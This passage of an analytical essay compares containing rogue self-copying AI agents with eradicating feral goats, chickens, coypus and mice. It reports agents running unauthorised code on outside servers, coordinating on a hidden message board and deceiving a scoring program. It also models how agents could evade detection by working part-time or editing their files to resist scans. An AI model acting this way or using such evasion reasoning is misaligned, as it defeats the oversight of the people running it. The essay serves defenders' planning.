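*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked on Isabela, the largest of the islands. Hunters in helicopters had shot most of the goats by January 2005, and the survivors were hard to find. Over the next three months the team released more than 700 Judas goats. Hunters shot 3,439 feral goats found with them and another 1,085 during the same operations. Some of the Judas goats were sterilised females put into prolonged heat to make them more attractive. The method is most valuable near the end of a campaign, when each remaining animal costs the most to find. On nearby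 Santiago, most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove, but the last ones cost more than $10,000.

Snakes are much less sociable than goats, but they gather to breed. *Mammalian lures monitored with time-lapse cameras increase detection of pythons and other snakes* lists radio-tagged "scout snakes" as one way to find others.

An AI agent can copy itself without company, so a Judas would have nothing to follow to an agent working alone. Agents that work together need some way to communicate, which can expose all of them. At OpenAI, a simple text search for the message board's name found almost every agent that had used it. METR checked this by tracing a random sample of messages and concluded that the agents in its set of transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. OpenAI had recorded what its agents did, which made them much easier to find than agents on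 strangers' machines would be.

A closer equivalent of the Judas goat would be an agent that joins the group on behalf of the defenders. OpenAI's agents might have been easy to fool, because anyone who could write to the board could use any name. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A defender could have exploited the same trust by posting a message.

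The agents eventually noticed the danger and, on 13 July, began signing some messages cryptographically after one of them had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents published keys for checking their signatures. Goats can't respond to a Judas goat in this way. But a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, so it would not have exposed an infiltrator that joined under its own name. At least one agent also accepted a signature without checking it.

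### Why hiding slows growth

A stored copy of an agent can stay hidden for years because it does nothing. A working agent uses electricity and processor time, sends traffic, and needs an account or a source of payment. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody could switch off an agent on outside hardware, because it would either pay for itself or run at the expense of people who didn't know it was there. But both arrangements leave evidence, because the agent's payments appear in a provider's records and an unwitting host may eventually question a bill.

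OpenAI's agents repeatedly revealed themselves through their activity. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, when agents were probing the internal network. On 4 July they used the package store so heavily that it stopped working, and on 19 July their unusual use of login credentials set off another alert. But detection didn't always lead to removal. OpenAI reports that after the June alert, staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

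An agent can reduce these traces by doing less, but then it also earns less and makes fewer copies. Suppose each agent working full time would add 0.3 copies a day, while defenders would remove 0.4 a day for each one running. The population would shrink. Whether it could survive by working part of the time depends on how quickly removals fall as activity drops. The table compares a case where halving activity halves the risk of removal with one where it cuts the risk to a quarter, because the defenders mainly notice heavy use.

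| Share of time active | Growth rate per day if halving activity halves removals | Growth rate per day if halving activity quarters removals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.075 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 37.5% | −0.038 | +0.056 |
| 10% | −0.01 | +0.026 |

In the first case, hiding delays the population's decline but can't reverse it. In the second, hiding lets a population grow that would otherwise die out. Growth is fastest when the agents work 37.5 per cent of the time, with the population doubling about every 12 days. Without defenders, a population of fully active agents would double every 2.3 days, so the need to hide cuts the growth rate by more than four-fifths. Ten doublings would take four months instead of about three weeks, which gives defenders more time to improve their methods.

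Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI agents. Defenders can influence it, though, because agents gain less from working slowly if a system also catches light use. An agent on a rented machine also has to pay for every hour, even when it limits its activity to avoid detection, whereas a python can rest most of the time because it needs few meals.

### Does an agent need a mind to hide?

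Some critics would object to saying that AI agents plan and hide. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that software can't have goals of its own. A living thing continually makes and repairs its own body, so it has a built-in goal of staying alive. An algorithm doesn't make itself, and its goals always come from someone else. Jaeger therefore considers "AI agent" a misnomer.

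The events at OpenAI partly support this view. An animal in a trap fights to get out, but several of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs. They tried hard to deceive the scoring program because they needed a passing score from it, and they seldom tried to hide from people. But a goal that comes from outside can also give an agent a reason to hide, since an agent told to earn money can't earn any after it is deleted. Jaeger's argument is a good reason not to assume that every agent will resist removal, but it doesn't show that none will.

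Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous, ill-defined problems. That now looks doubtful. When OpenAI's agents met tasks they couldn't solve, they switched to working out how to pass without solving them, and found previously unknown security flaws in the process.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* makes a related argument about deception, which in biology means sending false information that helps the sender survive or reproduce. A moth doesn't understand what its wings mimic, but its genes benefit from the mimicry. A language model in use gets no such benefit from misleading someone, so Boudry sees only "the appearance of deception", just as a chatbot that declares its love shows only the appearance of love. The argument is weaker for a rogue agent that copies itself, because copies that searchers miss can make more copies, which is the kind of feedback Boudry says is missing.

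Other critics blame the companies. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that OpenAI's agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, explains that a simple program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and prompts the model again. The model produces plausible text, which may be a terrible plan. Newport compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog and blaming the dog for the damage.

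Newport may be right about who is at fault, but someone would still have to stop the agents. Their behaviour was also less random than the comparison to a dog implies. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents seem to have looked for help mainly when they had an impossible task, a pattern defenders could use.

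People trying to remove an agent need to know how it behaves when they search for it, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for prevention. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That safeguard works only while somebody still controls the agent's instructions.

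## Do copies change over generations, as feral animals do?

A population can change without any of its members learning anything if some kinds leave more successors than others. This process, evolution by natural selection, seems to have altered Hawaii's feral chickens within a few decades. Copies of an AI agent don't evolve by default, because exact copies have no differences for selection to act on. They can start to evolve if agents edit the files they pass on.

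The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents (inheritance), and the differences must affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose some of an island's goats run from helicopters and others stand still, and hunters shoot the ones that stand still. If the kids of runners also tend to run, the herd will eventually be made up of runners. If all the goats behave alike, or if kids don't take after their parents, the shooting only makes the herd smaller.

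### The feral chickens of Kauai

Polynesian settlers brought red junglefowl, the wild form of the chicken, to the Hawaiian island of Kauai in about 1200. Domestic chickens came much later, and most of them escaped when hurricanes struck in 1982 and 1992. Martin Cerezo, López and colleagues (2023), in *Population structure and hybridisation in a population of Hawaiian feral chickens*, used DNA to date the mixing of the two groups to about 1981 (range 1976 to 1995). They also found clear ancestry from White Leghorns, an egg-laying breed. At two generations a year, the escaped birds went through 40 to 60 generations in the wild before researchers collected blood samples in 2013.

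Johnsson, Gering and colleagues (2016), in *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken*, searched the DNA of 23 of these birds for stretches where they were unusually alike. Such a stretch can form when a useful gene variant spreads quickly and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. The team found 37 stretches, 26 of which didn't match those that earlier researchers had found in domestic chickens. About 25 of the 37 seemed to come from the domestic birds and only six from the junglefowl. Life in the wild apparently favoured variants that farm chickens already carried, rather than turning the birds back into junglefowl.

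One of the stretches contains a gene linked to brooding. Modern laying hens almost never sit on their eggs, which suits farmers because a broody hen stops laying. In the wild, a hen that doesn't brood leaves no chicks. Other stretches contain genes linked to the size of the comb, which attracts mates. But Johnsson and colleagues warn that chance can also make birds alike, and they had no DNA from before the escape to compare. The junglefowl may also have sped up the change by supplying variants already suited to the wild.

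Other feral populations also keep some traits from domestication. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, conclude that going feral doesn't simply reverse domestication. A coat-colour variant that wolves acquired from dogs has spread across a continent, possibly because it helps them survive. Social behaviour seems to change more readily. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* reports that the dingo hunts and socialises more like a wolf than a dog.

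A reader who commented on one of Boudry's essays expects feral AI to keep much of its trained docility, as feral dogs do. Judging by Kauai's chickens, this depends on whether the docility reduces reproduction. Politeness to customers might last, because it helps an agent earn money. An agent's refusal to copy itself onto somebody else's server, such as the larger Qwen model often gave in Palisade's tests, reduces reproduction as a hen's failure to brood does. Selection would remove such refusals quickly if some agents refused and others didn't. If the agents were all identical, selection would have no such variation to act on, whereas Kauai's flocks already included birds that would brood.

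### What exact copying leaves out

Living things can't avoid variation entirely. Boudry and Friederich quote a figure of at most about one error for every 10 billion letters of DNA that cells copy, after proofreading and repair. But genomes are so long that a human child typically has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Even marbled crayfish, which clone themselves, build up small differences.

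Computers can check a copied file against a short code calculated from the original, and fetch the file again if it doesn't match. A million copies of a model's weights can therefore be identical. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as only marginal cases of natural selection because some spread more than others but nothing introduces variation. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues also note in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) that the viruses of the 1980s copied themselves but did not evolve.

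Agents with identical files can still behave differently, because a language model's output is usually partly random and because hosts differ. One copy may happen to find a well-hidden server while another trips an alarm. But a successor that receives only the original files doesn't inherit its parent's luck. If defenders delete 99 per cent of such a population, the survivors' successors will be no better at escaping than the deleted copies were.

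### Changes that later copies inherit

An agent that edits its own instructions and then copies itself passes the edit to every later copy. Later copies also inherit its notes, as they did in Anthropic's tests on unfamiliar devices. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

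An agent might change much more if somebody retrains its model, or if it switches to a different model and keeps its old files. No animal can replace its whole genome and keep its memories. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that a testing lab saw agents make this kind of switch unprompted.

Agents can also take changes from unrelated agents. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages. Unlike bacteria, a language model might work out what it needs to survive and then find code that provides it.

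To see how much this matters, suppose a population has filled the hosts available to it, so that each agent adds 0.2 copies a day and defenders delete 0.2 for each one running. A variant appears that adds copies at the same rate but loses only 0.18 a day. Its numbers relative to the ordinary kind then grow by about 2 per cent a day:

ratio after t days = starting ratio × e^(0.02t).

If the variant starts as one agent in 1,000, it makes up half the population after 345 days and 99 per cent after 575. As it spreads, hosts become scarcer and both kinds add fewer copies, but the gap between them stays at 0.02 a day. But by the formula for chance extinction, a line that starts with a single copy of this variant has a 90 per cent chance of dying out (0.18 ÷ 0.2 = 0.9).

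Suppose an agent rewrites its instructions and halves its losses in one step. The gap is then 0.1 a day. If the agent also puts the new instructions in a file that every other copy reads, the change can spread without any agent reproducing.

| Change | How it spreads | Time to go from 1 in 1,000 to half the population |
|---|---|---|
| Losses fall by 10% | From parent to copy | 345 days |
| Losses fall by 50% | From parent to copy | 69 days |
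| Either | Running agents read a shared file | Possibly minutes |

The closest real example of the bottom row is the message board at OpenAI, where one agent's method for getting into a Hugging Face server spread to most of the other agents within a day.

Deliberate changes can also be mistakes, since an agent that misunderstands how defenders find it may rewrite its instructions for the worse. If it passes the rewrite only to its own copies, selection will remove that line, but if every agent adopts it, the whole population suffers. A harmful mutation in a chicken, by contrast, affects only that bird and its descendants.

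### What evolved in Tierra

Software can also evolve without planning if somebody builds in a source of variation. Fortuna and colleagues describe how Steen Rasmussen added random mutations to Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. Many of the mutated programs were too unstable for proper experiments. A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, where programs could not write over one another's memory. The programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time.

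Tierra rewarded programs only for copying themselves quickly. Over many generations the programs became shorter, because a short program takes less time to copy. Some, which Ray called parasites, lost their own copying instructions and used those of other programs. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* adds that programs then evolved defences against the parasites, and that others evolved to exploit the parasites.

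Parasites have appeared in other systems too. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021), Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg started with a program they had designed to copy other programs, with a small chance of error. Short parasites arose almost immediately. In response, the original line became shorter and evolved a way to slow copying down, which reduced the parasites' advantage.

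These experiments are good evidence that cheating can evolve in programs with no intelligence and no human text to imitate. They are weaker evidence of how soon it would happen among AI agents, because the experimenters built in the errors and kept the programs inside a closed system. Ordinary software often stops working after a random change, but an agent's instructions may be more likely to keep working, since a language model can usually still follow a page of English after somebody deletes or rewords a sentence. If so, agent files could evolve more easily than ordinary programs or model weights.

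### Would removal breed resistance?

Müller and colleagues argue that imperfect attempts to control evolving AI will favour whatever evades control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry, who disputes much else in their paper, agrees that this would happen if AI systems began reproducing on their own.

Suppose 10,000 rogue agents are running, and 1 per cent of them carry a change that makes them harder to detect. A scan deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary agents but only half of those with the change. If nobody makes new copies between scans, the numbers are as follows.

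| | Ordinary agents | Harder to detect | Share that is harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first scan | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| After one scan | 99 | 50 | 34% |
| After two scans | 1 | 25 | 96% |

The defenders have deleted nearly all the agents, but the scan will work only half as well on the population that grows from the survivors. If all 10,000 agents had been identical, the first scan would have left about 100 and the second about one, and the scan would have been just as effective against that last agent.

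The antibiotic comparison therefore overstates the danger from exact copies. Bacteria constantly produce new mutants, so a large infection may contain some resistant cells before treatment starts. But the comparison understates the danger from agents that can edit their own files. A bacterium can't find out why its neighbours died, but an agent that survived a first scan might work out how the scan operated and write a defence before the second, so resistance could appear in a population that had none.

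The three scientists concluded that human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That makes sense as a goal for prevention, but once agents are loose, an imperfect scan is still better than none, since in the example it reduces 10,000 agents to 26. Doctors keep prescribing antibiotics despite resistance but try not to rely on one drug, and defenders could likewise use more than one kind of scan.

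### The argument over domestication

The current dispute goes back to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which is mainly about competition between companies and countries rather than escaped agents. Hendrycks argues that commercial AI already meets Lewontin's conditions, or soon will, because AI agents differ, new versions resemble old ones, and people copy the most useful versions more often. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread. Competition would therefore favour agents that deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wanted them.

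Hendrycks adds that AI could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. This may be true of edits to a program, but copying an agent onto a new host takes longer. Palisade's tests suggest an estimate of 2.7 hours per working copy, which would allow about 260,000 generations in 80 years. If the copies were exact, they would not evolve over any number of generations.

Boudry and Friederich replied in 2025 that the three conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets all three, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Selfish traits tend to spread when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI companies, customers and regulators select AI systems deliberately, and they mostly want ones that obey. Competition can also improve safety, as it did in aviation, where passengers avoid airlines whose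 planes crash.

This answer to the general argument is convincing, but it is weaker where buyers can't see the trait that matters. An airline's crashes make the news, while an AI system's deception may not. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are harder to inspect than aircraft, but point out that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

Müller and colleagues joined the dispute in April 2026, fearing a shift from "breeder" conditions, where people control reproduction, to "ecosystem" conditions, where they don't. They argue that because anyone can copy open-weight models and agent templates, many users already decide what spreads, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops and dogs each had their own preferences too, but were still breeders. If a criminal selects an AI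 system for its skill at fraud, he argues, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions rather than from blind evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) brought Boudry's answer to a wider audience in May.

Boudry is right that selection by many breeders still isn't blind. But people can also breed for survival in the wild. Suppose a criminal releases 20 versions of an agent, waits a month and makes more of whichever version has lost the fewest copies. The agents will become harder to remove, as they would under natural selection, even though a human is choosing. A breeder's involvement makes little difference to the people trying to remove them, except that the breeder could be arrested.

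The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes AI harder to control. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which don't help an animal escape control, whereas developers select AI for abilities that might. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess is a poor test because skill at it doesn't help a program break into a server, as programming skill does. Newer Claude models were far better than older ones at breaking into a server and installing a model on it. This supports the scientists' claim that selection for ability can weaken control, but it doesn't show that more capable models want to escape, which is the claim Boudry mainly objects to.

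### The exchange of July 2026

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short version of Boudry's objections, and Müller and two colleagues replied on 2 July. They appeal to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm. They add that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

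Boudry responds that caution also does harm, and blames the precautionary principle for needless opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Dog breeders also judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years.

The scientists have the better argument about rare failures, because a misjudged AI model can run as many copies, while a breeder who misjudges a puppy has only one dangerous dog. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time. A million runs after release would then produce about 100 disasters.

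The reply is less convincing about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite Palisade's experiments as a case of "unauthorized self-copying", although the experimenters had told the agents to copy the model. They concede that self-replication in AI is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it makes possible a shift to ecosystem conditions. Boudry doesn't deny that possibility and supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. In the earlier essay, Boudry thought it plausible that some AI would eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody released it. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

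### Has any population of agents met all three conditions?

On 10 July, Rana and Singh raised a practical objection that regulators can't act on the difference between breeder and ecosystem conditions unless they can tell when an AI system is moving from one to the other. They propose asking "Can this system become a lineage?", which means checking whether it can create new running copies, pass on changes, generate variation and reach outside resources such as cloud computers, and whether anything in its surroundings favours some variants over others.

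No publicly known population of AI agents has met Lewontin's three conditions outside human control. One of the closest cases, the Darwin Gödel Machine, keeps an archive of programming agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see such methods as a step towards ecosystem conditions, but Boudry points out that the agents' success depends on programming tests that people chose.

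| Population | Source of inherited variation | Do some variants reproduce more? | Who controls reproduction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most computer viruses | None | No inherited variants to compare | Nobody, after release |
| Programs in Tierra | Copying errors | Yes, those that copy faster | Nobody directly, but the system is closed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Rewritten code | Yes, mainly those that score well on tests | The designers, through the tests |
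| Palisade's chain of copies | None intended | Not tested | The experimenters |
| Agents on OpenAI's message board | Shared notes and methods | No, because OpenAI launched the agents | OpenAI |

Someone could combine the missing pieces without a scientific breakthrough. Agents like OpenClaw can already edit their own files, and agents have copied themselves from server to server in tests. If such agents kept finding hosts on their own and some edits helped them last longer, all three conditions would hold.

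Rana and Singh would forbid agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require developers to test whether they can shut a system down. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their proposals are prohibitions, and they don't say how much variation or how large a difference in reproduction should count as dangerous. Their rules also depend on developers following them, so they could help prevent a rogue population but couldn't control an existing one.

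Their proposal that developers record how each agent's prompts, memory and tools descend from earlier versions could still help after an escape. An investigator who found two versions of a rogue agent could compare them with these records to see what had changed since the escape. If the newer version was spreading faster because of an inherited change that no person had made or selected, that would be the first good evidence of AI agents evolving in the wild.

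## Which methods of animal containment still work?

Containment keeps a population inside a boundary, and eradication removes every member for good. Pest managers have achieved both on islands, where the sea stops animals from leaving and new ones from arriving. Rogue AI agents on the internet face no such barrier. But a company can stop thousands of agents at once by closing an account, and pest managers have no equivalent method for animals.

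Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, a study from the mid-1990s that later went online, list six conditions for eradication:

1. People remove animals faster than the population grows, however few are left.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that could breed is at risk.
4. People can detect the animals when few are left.
5. The benefits justify the cost, compared with continuing control.
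6. The law and the public allow it.

If any of the first three fails, some animals will survive or return. The other three determine whether eradication makes more sense than continuing control, which means killing part of the population every year. Bomford and O'Brien recommend continuing control in most cases. When they wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate pest from any continent.

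Eradication usually works on islands. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) collected 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. They give a success rate of 88 per cent (1,081 of 1,227 attempts), which excludes 167 attempts after which the animals came back. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 78 per cent. They also note that people tend not to report failures. Many of the islands were also tiny, and half of the successful rat eradications covered about 10 hectares or less.

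### Removing agents faster than they multiply

Killing animals leaves more food for the survivors, which then breed faster. Bomford and O'Brien list culled populations in which feral horses grew by 20 per cent a year, goats by 75 per cent and pigs by 86 per cent. At that last rate, hunters have to kill 46 per cent of the pigs every year to keep their number steady. If agents double every week, defenders have to delete half of them every week. If they double every three hours, as they might when hosts are always available, a daily sweep has to delete 99.6 per cent of them.

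Deleting agents could also make the rest multiply faster. In the earlier example, agents share $1 million a day in earnings, and each pays $100 a day in rent and saves a week's rent before making a copy. With 9,000 agents, saving that much takes each one 63 days. If defenders delete half of them, each remaining agent earns twice as much and needs less than six days. Cutting the agents' total income, such as by warning buyers, reduces the number that can survive and doesn't help those that remain.

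Where people remove animals also affects whether removal works. Coypus, large South American rodents, escaped from British fur farms and damaged crops and river banks in eastern England. WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals* describes how trappers in the 1960s started at the edges of the coypus' range and worked inwards. Meanwhile, the coypus bred rapidly in their best habitat, the wetlands of the Broads, and moved back into the cleared areas.

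*The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) describes a more successful campaign that began in 1981. A research laboratory used data from thousands of dissected coypus to estimate the population and predict how it would change. The 24 trappers put some of their traps on floating rafts, which worked 50 per cent better than traps on land. Because eradication would end the trappers' jobs, the organisers offered them a bonus of up to three years' pay if they achieved it within six years. The number of adults fell from about 6,000 in 1981 to almost none by spring 1987, partly because of cold winters.

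For rogue agents, the equivalent of the Broads would be whatever supplies most of their new hosts, such as one careless hosting company or one common security flaw. Defenders who start there slow the agents' copying as well as reduce their number. If they only delete the agents they find, new copies may keep replacing the old ones.

The last few animals usually take the most work to remove. Raoul Island in New Zealand covers less than 30 square kilometres, but removing its goats took 12 years, and the last goat took 1,000 days of hunters' time. The survivors had learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more to eat as the plants grew back, and their birth rate doubled.

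The last copies of a rogue agent can be easier to find than the last animals in a population. Once defenders have an automatic scan that recognises the agent, checking a machine takes the same effort whether 10,000 copies are left or one. This advantage disappears if the agent changes enough for the scan to miss it, or if it runs on machines the defenders can't scan.

Bomford and O'Brien note that managers may not have to kill every animal, because a very small population may die out on its own. Agents that need partners to break into new hosts may have a similar minimum population, as Crawley and Tanaka suggest, but a copy that can work alone has no such minimum.

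### Few networks are islands

The sea makes eradication easier because it keeps out most replacements and gives searchers a definite area to cover. But rats swim well and travel on boats, and they account for 135 of the 167 cases in Spatz and colleagues' data where the pest came back.

How far an animal travels can matter more to eradication than how fast it breeds. The ecologist Michael Usher, whom Bomford and O'Brien cite, drew this lesson from three trapping campaigns in Britain. Trappers eradicated coypus and muskrats, which breed quickly but spread slowly. They failed with mink, which breed more slowly but travel much further. AI agents could multiply faster than mink and can reach a host on another continent as easily as one in the next room.

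Some networks do resemble islands. A laboratory or factory may run computers with no outside connection, and their owner can switch them all off, erase them and reinstall everything from clean copies. Most organisations need the internet, so they rely instead on filters at the edge of the network, which work more like a fence.

Fences need constant maintenance. In Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia, managers believed they had killed every resident fox across 204 square kilometres. The first poisoning cost 18,000 Australian dollars. Poisoning along the margins to keep new foxes out cost another 16,000 dollars a year, and some still got through. A barrier between computers can also have a gap that its builders overlooked, such as the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

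People can undo an eradication as well. Bomford and O'Brien doubt that anyone could eradicate feral cats where families keep cats as pets, and they report that hunters in Australia released goats to have something to shoot. Rogue agents might similarly add to their numbers by recruiting some of the many agents that people run for ordinary work.

California's officials counted 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly. Defenders against rogue agents might likewise clear every known copy and face a nearly identical agent a month later because somebody released another one.

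### Reaching every copy

A method that kills nearly every animal still fails to eradicate the population if it can't reach the rest. Managers removed the possums from Kapiti Island in New Zealand by combining traps, poison and trained dogs, so possums that escaped one method were still at risk from another.

The attempt to remove mice from Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, relied mainly on poison. The mice kill up to 2 million birds a year. In 2021, helicopters spread poisoned bait over all 65 square kilometres twice, and over some areas a third time. For the plan to work, every mouse had to find and eat a lethal dose. The planners had prepared for heavy rain, and they had no reason from earlier trials to worry about other animals eating the bait.

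*A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (Samaniego, 2022) reports that about 85 per cent of the bait in one lowland area disappeared within five nights of the second drop. Invasive slugs, which the eradication team hadn't expected, seemed to be the main cause. The team responded with a third drop, but some mice survived. Nobody can be sure that they survived because of the slugs, though mice in areas without bait would have had a better chance. Mice are difficult to eradicate in general. In Spatz and colleagues' data, 51 of 70 completed attempts (73 per cent) succeeded.

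Methods for removing agents have gaps too. A model provider can't block an agent that uses another company's model, the police can't seize a server in a country that refuses to help, and antivirus software doesn't run on most TV boxes. Using several methods together would leave fewer gaps, as it did on Kapiti, and selection would be less likely to favour copies that evade just one of them.

Stored copies make complete removal even harder. Defenders might have to keep checking for years, as people clearing weeds do until the buried seeds are gone.

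### When to declare success

By the third bait drop on Gough Island, cameras and other devices had detected no mice for weeks, but a camera later filmed a live one. BBC News' *Heartbreak over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice* quotes Andrew Callender, one of the organisers, who presumed there were more.

Britain was more careful with the coypu. On 11 January 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, said that the trapping had succeeded but that nobody could be certain the animal was extinct, according to Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament. Three staff kept searching. That November, after a member of the public reported a coypu, they confirmed that one was still alive, and trappers later caught an old adult about four miles away. No wild coypus have been confirmed since, according to *A success story*, an account of the campaign.

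A run of empty searches is weak evidence that the target is gone if it has learned to avoid them. Bomford and O'Brien want a measure that reaches zero only when the population does, though it need not be an exact count. Fraud complaints would be a poor measure for rogue agents, because the complaints would also stop if the agents stopped committing fraud but kept running. Inspecting a random sample of servers would be better, since it could also find agents that cause no trouble.

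Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. Such models need realistic numbers, but nobody has measured how quickly new copies of rogue agents appear outside experiments or how quickly people remove them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* proposes seven patterns of behaviour that could signal a growing loss of control. The institute borrowed its approach from intelligence agencies, which use such signs to track emerging threats. It says some of the patterns have already appeared in experiments or real use. Watching for these signs in a single agent could help before there is a population of agents to count.

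### Costs, bystanders and permission

Eradication costs a lot at the start and pays off later, so its value depends on how much people discount the future. Suppose, using Bomford and O'Brien's figures, that a campaign costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and then prevents $8 of damage per hectare every year forever. Without discounting, the campaign pays for itself after 30 years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, it never does, because the costs are worth about $98 per hectare today and all the benefits only about $31.

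Discounting matters much less for AI agents, since a successful removal campaign would probably take weeks or months. The value of removing them depends more on how long it takes for somebody to release another agent. Partial success can also be worthwhile. Mice survived the campaign on Gough Island, but the RSPB, the charity that led it, later reported in *Phenomenal seabird breeding success on Gough Island* that seabirds had an exceptionally good breeding season.

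Eradication campaigns can also harm bystanders. When Britain eradicated the muskrat in the 1930s, the traps caught seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles. Suppose a model provider serves 10 million legitimate agents and 1,000 rogue ones. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the rogue agents but wrongly flags one legitimate agent in 1,000 would cut off 950 rogue agents and 10,000 legitimate ones. Unlike the trapped animals, the affected customers can complain and the company can restore their accounts, but a provider that expects 10,000 complaints may hesitate to use the filter.

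Public support can decide whether an eradication succeeds. When the US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The Navy then had to use non-lethal methods, which didn't work. Eradication is generally harder on islands with human residents, where Spatz and colleagues report a success rate of 82 per cent.

Few people are likely to feel as protective of rogue agents as they do of goats. Some may still defend the agents, such as customers who like their cheap work, just as Australian exporters profit from feral pigs. Anyone trying to remove the agents would also need permission to search private machines in many countries at once, much as hunters need access to private land.

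RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a mock US National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible proved essential to shaping the international response. A government that suspects a rival of launching the attack may be slow to share information with that rival, even if both countries want the agents gone.

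### What a two-week delay costs

Acting early works well against animals. A new population is small, occupies a small area, and people aren't yet used to living with it. After a pair of Himalayan porcupines escaped from a wildlife park in Devon in 1969, trappers had only a handful of animals to catch. Even so, the job took eight person-years, and the last porcupine wasn't caught until 1979. Baker puts the cost at about 175,000 euros, compared with 5 million for the coypu.

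A new population of agents is also small, but it may already be spread across several countries, and it could outgrow a response that would be fast enough for porcupines. The table shows how many agents there would be if defenders noticed a population at 100 copies and then took a fixed time to act.

| Time taken to act | Agents if numbers double every week | Agents if numbers double every day |
|---|---|---|
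| 1 day | 110 | 200 |
| 3 days | 135 | 800 |
| 7 days | 200 | 12,800 |
| 14 days | 400 | 1.6 million |

A shortage of hosts would probably stop the growth well before 1.6 million. Still, acting a week sooner would leave defenders with 200 fewer agents in the slower case and more than a million fewer in the faster one. At the fastest growth rate measured for brown rats, 100 rats would increase to only 123 during a two-week delay.

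Faster growth also leaves less time to respond. Suppose the defenders can handle at most 10,000 agents in one operation and first notice the agents when there are 100. They then have about 46 days if the number doubles weekly, but less than a week if it doubles daily. A response that takes two weeks would be in time only at the slower rate.

Earlier detection helps less when the agents multiply quickly. Noticing them when there are ten, instead of 100, gains 23 days if their numbers double weekly but only about three days if they double daily. Against agents that multiply that quickly, defenders would have to act faster, by agreeing in advance who may shut down what. *Personality Self-Replicators* urges hosting companies, model providers and financial firms to make such plans before the problem appears.

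An early alarm doesn't help if people dismiss it, as OpenAI's staff did with the alert of 27 June. Hugging Face locked the agents out 16 days later, enough time for a population that doubled every two days to grow 256-fold.

### Cutting off many agents at once

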